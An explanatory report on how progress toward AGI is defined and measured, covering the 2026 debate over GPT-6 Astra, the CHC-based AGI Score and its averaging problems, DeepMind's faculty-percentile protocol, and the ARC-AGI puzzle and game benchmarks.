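# Tests of progress toward AGI, and what parameter counts, latency, modularity and autonomous learning show

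## What does it mean to measure progress toward AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, but definitions differ beyond that. To estimate how far off AGI is, forecasters need indicators, which are observable signs of progress such as a test score or the size of a model. Which indicators are worth watching depends on how one defines AGI.

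On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disagreed, and expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*). In October Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Four scholars had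 already argued in February, before Astra's release, that AI has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*).

They were all judging much the same technology, but by different standards. Brockman cited Astra's ability to operate a computer, "often at superhuman speed", and its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that puts systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also tested Astra and called the result meaningful progress, but said it was not claiming AGI. Hassabis wants a system to show the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training one only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, a test very few humans would pass.

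AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold for their claims. Brockman also described AGI in terms that are difficult to measure. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had once been in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

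### What people have meant by AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. He described machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", would acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could stand in for a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. This definition covers how a system is built (its complexity), how it runs (its speed) and what it can do, so a forecaster who took it literally would have to track all three.

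According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book describes AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, solving varied problems in varied contexts, and learning to solve problems that it "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Legg and Goertzel also popularised a simpler definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Unlike Gubrud's, this definition doesn't mention the brain or speed. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI* that it is ambiguous about which tasks and which people it means.

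OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This at least suggests something to measure, since statistics on wages and output already exist. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear price, and that a system might be able to do a job without ever doing it, because laws or customs prevent it. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, further objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, which would mean the threshold could move while the AI stayed the same.

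Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig took a permissive view in 2023, arguing that language models were already AGI because they could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. Generality and level of skill are separate dimensions. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares only about generality will therefore announce AGI years before someone who also requires a high level of skill.

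### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned those two dimensions into a grid. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The entries below are the ones they gave in 2023.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
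| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none yet |

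A general system is rated at a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. Early ChatGPT wrote short essays at a Competent level but was still Emerging at mathematics, so it was rated Emerging overall.

The grid explains much of the disagreement over Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI fits level 1, Legg's early definition fits level 2, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits level 4. People can therefore agree on every fact about a model while using definitions of AGI that are three levels apart.

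It also shows that the phrase "matches people" is ambiguous. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of writing English counts only people fluent in English. A Competent AGI would thus equal the median practitioner at most cognitive skills at once, which no human being does. Chen and colleagues take the opposite approach. They argue that we call individual people generally intelligent even though they know little outside their own fields, so it is unfair to ask more of a machine. Three years after the grid, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the comparison group to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which sets a much lower bar on specialised tasks than a comparison with skilled adults.

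Morris and colleagues set out six principles to accompany the grid. A definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not the processes behind them. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. It should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Its test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, and it should define stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

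They did not supply the test. They left open which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks" and what share of them a system must pass, and guessed that the share was very high but less than all. They did notice that refuting a claim to AGI is far easier than establishing one. Refuting it takes only several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, which is what Walsh was betting on with the eight-year-old.

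### Parameters, tokens and compute

Some of the indicators that people use are quantities from machine learning, and a few terms are needed to follow them.

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Adjustable numbers in the calculation, called parameters or weights, determine what the model does. During training, a computer sets these numbers by feeding the model text, comparing its prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusting the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the model further by having it attempt tasks and adjusting the parameters toward whatever worked.

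Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. For the main phase there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. (Some designs use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case the formula applies to that part.)

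Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. This takes only the two operations per parameter, so the same model performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token and 10¹⁴ for a 500-token reply. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises about a hundredfold, and the answer may be much better even though the parameters are the same. So a model has no single level of ability that can be inferred from its size.

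### Five kinds of indicator

Test results are the most familiar kind of evidence about progress toward AGI. Someone gives the system a task and scores the result. The tasks include sets of exam-like questions, puzzles, long tasks and paid work.

The main inputs to an AI system are parameters and compute. OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Many people take a figure like that as a sign of progress, but Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, sees it as closer to the opposite. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet, and would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading.

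Speed usually means latency, the time between a request and the response. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should always measure it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. But they leave it off their list of cognitive faculties because it also depends on hardware and the network. According to Erika Johnson's account of their essay for the University of California, Chen and his co-authors regard speed as a possible product of general intelligence, not a defining quality.

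Internal design is how a system is put together, for instance whether it consists of modules, which are distinct parts with distinct functions. Manner of learning is how the system acquires its abilities, particularly whether it can gain lasting skills from its own experience without engineers retraining it. Learning has a stronger claim than the other system properties to be part of the definition of AGI. In Gubrud's definition the machine acquires knowledge, and in Goertzel's it learns to solve new problems. Murray Shanahan's 2015 definition is based entirely on learning and describes an AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human.

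Chen and his co-authors argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by their behaviour and conversation, without inspecting what is inside them. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a big enough look-up table could in principle give the right typed answer to everything, and nobody would think the table intelligent. When we infer intelligence from a person's answers, we already know that a human brain produced them, and he holds that this knowledge is a proper part of the evidence.

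Whether a forecaster should consider how an AI system works depends on what they want to predict. If they only want to predict whether AI can do a certain job, a look-up table that did the job would count. But no test covers every task, and forecasters usually also want to know how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tried. Knowing how the system works helps predict this, even for someone who defines AGI purely by what it can do.

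### What a good indicator needs

Measuring progress toward AGI first requires a clear definition. Two people who disagree about AGI should still be able to agree on whether a system meets the definition. OpenAI's other description of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", is too vague for that. Rebecca Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools.

A measure of progress also needs a link to what we care about. Most indicators are proxies for something that is hard to measure directly, and a proxy that works for humans may not work for machines. Chess, for example, turned out to be much easier for computers than the general reasoning it seemed to require.

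Another problem is that a trivial solution can meet a milestone. If someone had proposed "an AI publishes a book" as a milestone in 1980, a program named Racter would have met it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a volume of near-nonsense whose appeal was that a computer had written it. System properties such as parameter count and latency have the same weakness, since an engineer can pad a network with parameters that do nothing useful, and even a pocket calculator has very low latency.

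Finally, an indicator should give early warning. Mass replacement of office workers would be persuasive evidence of AGI, but employers reorganise slowly, so the evidence would come too late for a forecast to be of much use. Graded measures help because they show partial progress before AGI is reached. Measures of abilities that current systems lack also help, because a long run of new achievements may all rely on one ability that systems already had.

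These requirements conflict. Training compute is precise, and a developer can know it before the model exists, but it is only loosely related to any particular ability. Performance in real jobs is the most closely related to ability, but it tends to be available last.

### Newell's list

Researchers listed speed and learning among the abilities a theory of the mind should explain long before large language models existed. Allen Newell, who helped write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, worried that psychologists were building theories that each explained one narrow finding. In 1980, and again in the 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell listed about a dozen things that the human mind does at once and argued that a theory of the mind should account for all of them. In 2003, John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, reworked these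 lists into twelve criteria called the Newell Test.

The first criterion is flexible behaviour. The second is operation in real time, meaning at human speed, so a theory that implies recognising a face takes an hour is wrong, however accurate the recognition. The others are adaptive behaviour, a vast store of knowledge, robustness to the unexpected, the integration of different kinds of knowledge, natural language, a sense of self, learning from the environment, development from infancy, an origin in evolution, and realisation in a brain. Anderson and Lebiere graded two theories against the list, their own ACT-R and classical connectionism, which used small precursors of today's neural networks. Both had clear strengths and gaps that a single overall mark would have hidden.

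Newell's criteria were meant for explaining the human mind, so only some of them apply to recognising an artificial one. A machine need not have evolved or fit inside a skull. Flexible behaviour clearly does apply, since it is close to what "general" means. It is less clear whether a machine must operate in real time or learn, because it might make up for slowness by taking longer, or for an inability to learn with an enormous stock of knowledge acquired in advance.

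## Can general intelligence be scored with a battery of human abilities?

Newell wrote his list to grade theories of the mind. Two groups have since proposed grading AI systems in a similar way, by listing the abilities that make up human intelligence, testing a system on each, and comparing the results with what people can do. The first group adds up the results to get a single percentage, while the second, from Google DeepMind, keeps them separate.

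### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It specifies these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of testing people.

The theory rests on a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many people many different tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, and they also tend, more weakly, to be good at remembering digits or rotating shapes. CHC theory sorts these patterns into three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing, each covering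 several narrow ones. The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who are good at one broad ability to be good at the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

Hendrycks and colleagues take ten abilities from the theory, make each worth 10% of the total, and call the sum an AGI Score. A system that gets 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
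|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve algebra and calculus problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | reverse a list after adding an item | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
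| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses of a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | spot what is missing from a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech; keep a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | react quickly to a simple signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Scores rose 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in about two and a half years. There are good reasons not to extrapolate that pace, which would put a system at 100% in early 2029. At least 12 of the 30 points came from tests that use images or sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it. Developers can't repeat the gain from adding those abilities. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks, did not improve at all between the two models.

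### How one ability is tested

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on learned habits. Its ten points have five parts:

- Deduction (2 points) requires 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions on which people score about that much.
- Induction (4 points) uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a grid of shapes follows a hidden rule and the test-taker supplies the missing piece.
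- Theory of mind (2 points) means working out what other people know or believe. If a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside and Mary carries it to the till, does she know about the mould? A system must match people on two sets of such questions.
- Planning (1 point) requires 90% on two benchmarks, with problems such as fitting three cities into a trip when only some of them have direct flights.
- Adaptation (1 point) uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by a rule that nobody has explained, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Fewer than 15 errors earns the point.

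For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of matrices, each with a picture version and a verbal version. They score pictures and words separately, and for each the system gets no points if it would fall below the 50th percentile of the human population, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two from the 90th up. GPT-5 got two of the four points for induction, none for adaptation, and full marks on the other three parts, for a total of seven.

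Scoring in steps like this loses information, since a system could climb from the 51st percentile to the 89th without its score changing. Each ability also has a ceiling. The hardest mathematics in the battery is roughly at the level of school competitions and early university calculus, and GPT-5 already has all ten points. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, but none of that improvement could add to an AGI Score. This is deliberate, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure breadth at a human level. But it means that a score of 57% shouldn't be read as "57% as capable as a person".

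The total is also inexact, because the battery is a list of tasks and not a fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could score the same system differently. They usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient. The grader should also try rephrased questions, in case the system was trained on the originals.

### What an average leaves out

Imagine two systems that both total 57%. System A scores 57% on every ability. System B scores zero on three abilities and about 81.4% on the other seven. The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean:

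arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

This comes to 57% for both. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

For A this is still 57%, but for B it is zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

Suppose B's three zeros are in vision, hearing and long-term memory storage. Then B can't follow a video meeting or remember it the next day, however good it is at algebra. The arithmetic mean treats strengths as making up for weaknesses even where they plainly can't. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

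The geometric mean isn't obviously better, though. A falls well short of an educated adult at everything, so it is hard to think of a job it could do, while B might be an excellent programmer. A is the more general system, but B probably matters more to someone forecasting how much work a system will do next year. Real systems look more like B, with uneven profiles that researchers call "jagged". GPT-5's scores range from full marks in mathematics to zero in memory storage.

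Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. Both means belong to a family with an adjustable exponent *p*:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* give weak areas more weight. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the figure in the table.

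Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although GPT-5's zero on memory should make the geometric mean zero. The calculation avoids this by replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks. Replacing it with 1% instead would give about 39%. Nobody can measure memory well enough to choose between those two values, so the 16% mostly reflects an arbitrary constant.

How one divides the abilities matters just as much. If storing and retrieving long-term memories counted as one ability, GPT-5 would score 20% on it, no ability would have a score of zero, and the geometric mean would be about 54%. Within on-the-spot reasoning, Fourati's weighted geometric mean lowers GPT-5's score from 70% to 19%, mostly because GPT-5 failed one card-sorting test worth a single point.

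Fourati supports the 24% figure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a score on a puzzle set depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so there is no reason for it to match a percentage of human ability.

Forecasters should also expect these stricter measures to jump. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. Someone following only the geometric mean would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden leap, even though developers had only partly fixed one weakness.

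No CHC total seems to have been published for any model after GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati applied the same family of means to later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten abilities. Models with similar averages on these benchmarks often differed sharply once the calculation penalised low scores on individual benchmarks. AGI Society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The 57% score therefore belongs to a model from 2025 and is weak evidence of how far AI has progressed since.

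### DeepMind's profile of percentiles

A score of 100% from Hendrycks and colleagues stands for someone who has mastered everything in the battery, which is more than having a degree, so plenty of graduates would presumably fall short of it. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind complain that earlier proposals lack solid comparisons with real people, and also miss parts of human cognition. They name ten faculties of their own. Eight are building blocks:

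- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches)

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight at once.

In the first of the protocol's three steps, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. Developers should not have access to these tasks in advance, since a system trained on the answers may do well without having the ability. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. They should also vary in difficulty, because some things that people find easy are hard for AI.

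Next, the evaluators give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults get the same instructions and tools as the system and answer in the same way.

Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty, which Burnell and colleagues don't combine. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten should do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from such a result.

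Few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which raises the share. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. So even the middle standard describes someone unusually well-rounded, and a machine could fail it while being more consistent than most people.

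Percentiles also have drawbacks, because they show rank but not how far apart the scores are. If 95 out of 100 adults get all twenty questions right on an easy test, a system that gets nineteen right ranks below 95% of them because of one mistake. At the top, a system slightly better than everyone gets the same percentile as one that is far better.

### Do human abilities describe machines?

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. It is based on factor analysis, which can only find abilities that vary, so it misses anything that all healthy adults do equally well, however essential. A test can also mean something different when a machine takes it. People use the same limited working memory to reverse a list of digits in their heads as they do to follow an argument, so doing well at the first is some evidence that they can do the second. A ten-line program can reverse a list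 of any length, but we learn nothing from this about what else it can do.

In people, reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this doesn't necessarily hold for AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than hearing. They also refer readers to psychologists who dispute CHC theory even as an account of people.

Their approach can still work despite these objections if one treats the theory as a checklist. If educated adults can do something and a system can't, the system doesn't match them, however its abilities are organised. But a low score is more trustworthy than a high one, because a system may pass a test using a method that doesn't work for anything else.

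*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to settle claims about AGI, argues that borrowing the list of ten abilities from psychology keeps developers from quietly narrowing the definition to whatever their models are good at, because the list existed before anyone tested a model on it. But breadth across ten areas doesn't guarantee that a system will cope with unfamiliar conditions. The psychological theory's long history is also not evidence for the decisions Hendrycks and colleagues made specifically for AI, such as how to adapt and weight the tests.

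The objection applies less to Burnell and colleagues, because they also draw on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. They still expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and they note that AI systems already have abilities with no human counterpart, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They don't yet have evidence that the faculties matter in practice. It seems likely that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

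### Weights and tools

Equal weights are arbitrary. A system earns one point for planning and one point, under retrieval, for quickly listing words that rhyme or start with a given letter. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, and doubling the weight of mathematics would raise it to 61%. Merging knowledge, literacy and mathematics into one ability, because all three are learned at school, would lower it to 47%. None of these changes would make GPT-5 an AGI or lower it to GPT-4's level, but they shift the total enough that a five-point difference between two models wouldn't mean much. Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights as a way of staying neutral about which abilities matter most in AI. DeepMind avoids weighting faculties by not adding up their scores, though it still has to combine the tasks within each one.

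Tools can also cover for a missing ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A model that can't reliably recall facts can look them up, and one that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge transcript each time. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient and eventually break down, and that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. So they switch off external tools in many of their tests, including arithmetic and factual recall, but allow a search engine for questions about current affairs.

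Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. They admit that this can invalidate a test. A system that searches the internet during a history quiz has shown only that it can search. Giving the human participants a search engine as well makes the comparison fair, but the quiz still doesn't measure what either of them remembers. It makes sense to allow search when predicting whether AI can do a job in which everyone has a search engine, and to turn it off when predicting where a system will fail without one.

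### How much of DeepMind's evaluation exists

The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe three imaginary systems. The tests needed for a real profile did not exist yet. Test coverage had large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks for other faculties were public, so models might have trained on them.

To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind announced a $200,000 competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, giving outsiders a month to submit tests of those four faculties and executive functions. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes entering two benchmarks with a partner and winning a prize for the one on executive functions. According to nocode.tech, a site about software tools, one of the four grand prizes in June went to GAUGE,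 which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The site also reports online complaints that another grand-prize winner was obviously AI-generated. Even the best entries would need private questions, independent checks and a large human sample to meet DeepMind's protocol.

On 24 November 2026 DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 prompts. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) says it tests whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time. This standard is stricter than it may seem, because a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. Burnell and colleagues had identified one weakness the benchmark addresses,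 that the same AI system can give very different answers when it repeats an evaluation task. But the benchmark doesn't measure the ten faculties separately. Almost nine months after proposing the framework, DeepMind does not appear to have published the full set of tasks, the human baseline or a profile of any real model.

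## Do puzzles that resist memorisation measure general intelligence?

Both batteries test what a system can already do. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written expert knowledge. The resulting system can excel at the tasks its developers chose in advance and still be useless at the next one. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

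### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, taking into account scope, prior knowledge, experience and generalisation difficulty. Scope is the range of tasks, which for a general AI should resemble the range that people can learn. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts learning, whether from evolution or its programmers. Experience is the data and practice it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test differs from the practice. For example, someone who has had a week of driving lessons on one street will find it much harder to drive in a foreign city than on that street again.

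A system is more intelligent, then, if it becomes good at tasks that differ a lot from its practice, starting with little knowledge and using little experience. Schematically, each task in the scope contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and Chollet averages over the tasks. If two people start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at chess, but one needed fifty games and the other five thousand, the first is more intelligent by this standard.

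The full formula expresses prior knowledge, experience and difficulty in terms of the shortest computer programs that would solve a task. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate a real system's intelligence this way. Chollet designed a set of puzzles as a practical substitute.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether everything we mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, though it grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. A judge with forty years' experience may learn new things slowly and still reason better than a student who learns quickly.

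### A grid puzzle

The puzzles, first published as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now go by the name ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This is one pair from a puzzle in the public training set, with squares for coloured cells and dots for blank ones:

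```
Input:      Output:
■ · ■       ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
· · ·       · · · · · · · · ·
· ■ ·       · ■ · · · · · ■ ·
            · · · · · · · · ·
            · · · · · · · · ·
            · · · · · · · · ·
            · · · ■ · ■ · · ·
            · · · · · · · · ·
            · · · · ■ · · · ·
```

The output has nine blocks, one for each cell of the input. Each block is a copy of the whole input if its cell is coloured, and blank otherwise. This pair also fits the rule "put copies in the top corners and the bottom middle", but the other pairs rule that out because their coloured cells are in other places. The test-taker is given a new grid with six coloured cells and must fill in all 81 output cells correctly.

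Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help, and a handful of examples is too few for the statistical learning that works on large datasets. The puzzles also require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry, so schooling gives little advantage. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test.

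### ARC-AGI-1 and the arrival of reasoning models

In a 2020 competition, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. Its program tried combinations of simple hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. So a program could score about 20% with almost none of the general intelligence that Chollet wanted to measure.

Language models did even worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had greatly increased training compute in between. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but the scored puzzles were different.

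o3 stood out for reasoning at length before it answered. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time to show precisely when this kind of reasoning arrived. This supports using the test as an indicator, since scores on many other tests had been rising for years without showing that anything was missing.

The last 12 points of o3's score required 172 times as much computation, but the price of such scores soon fell. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at its lowest reasoning setting for $0.67 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

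### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules, apply rules in sequence, or use shapes as symbols. People need about five minutes for each. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that a typical member of the public gets 60%, and that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. o3 scored 3%, four months after doing very well on the first version.

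The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the spending limit for entrants as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Commercial models scored higher but cost more, with Opus 4.8 reaching 72% at $2.74 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Competition scores had also risen by December, when four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

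The foundation suspects that part of this improvement comes from a subtler kind of memorisation rather than better reasoning. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model has trained on so many of the possible puzzles that a new one closely resembles some it has already seen. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the standard ARC code that matches numbers to colours, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that Gemini 3 had seen data in the ARC format, which is unsurprising for a public benchmark, but it doesn't show how much that data raised the model's score.

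Two models that scored well on the first two versions of ARC-AGI did much worse on the third, which uses unfamiliar games instead of static puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8% on the same tests. Either these models had practised on static puzzles, or exploring an unfamiliar game takes abilities that static puzzles don't require. Under either explanation, a forecaster who took 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of general skill at learning would have been badly wrong.

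### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

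The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to try out candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

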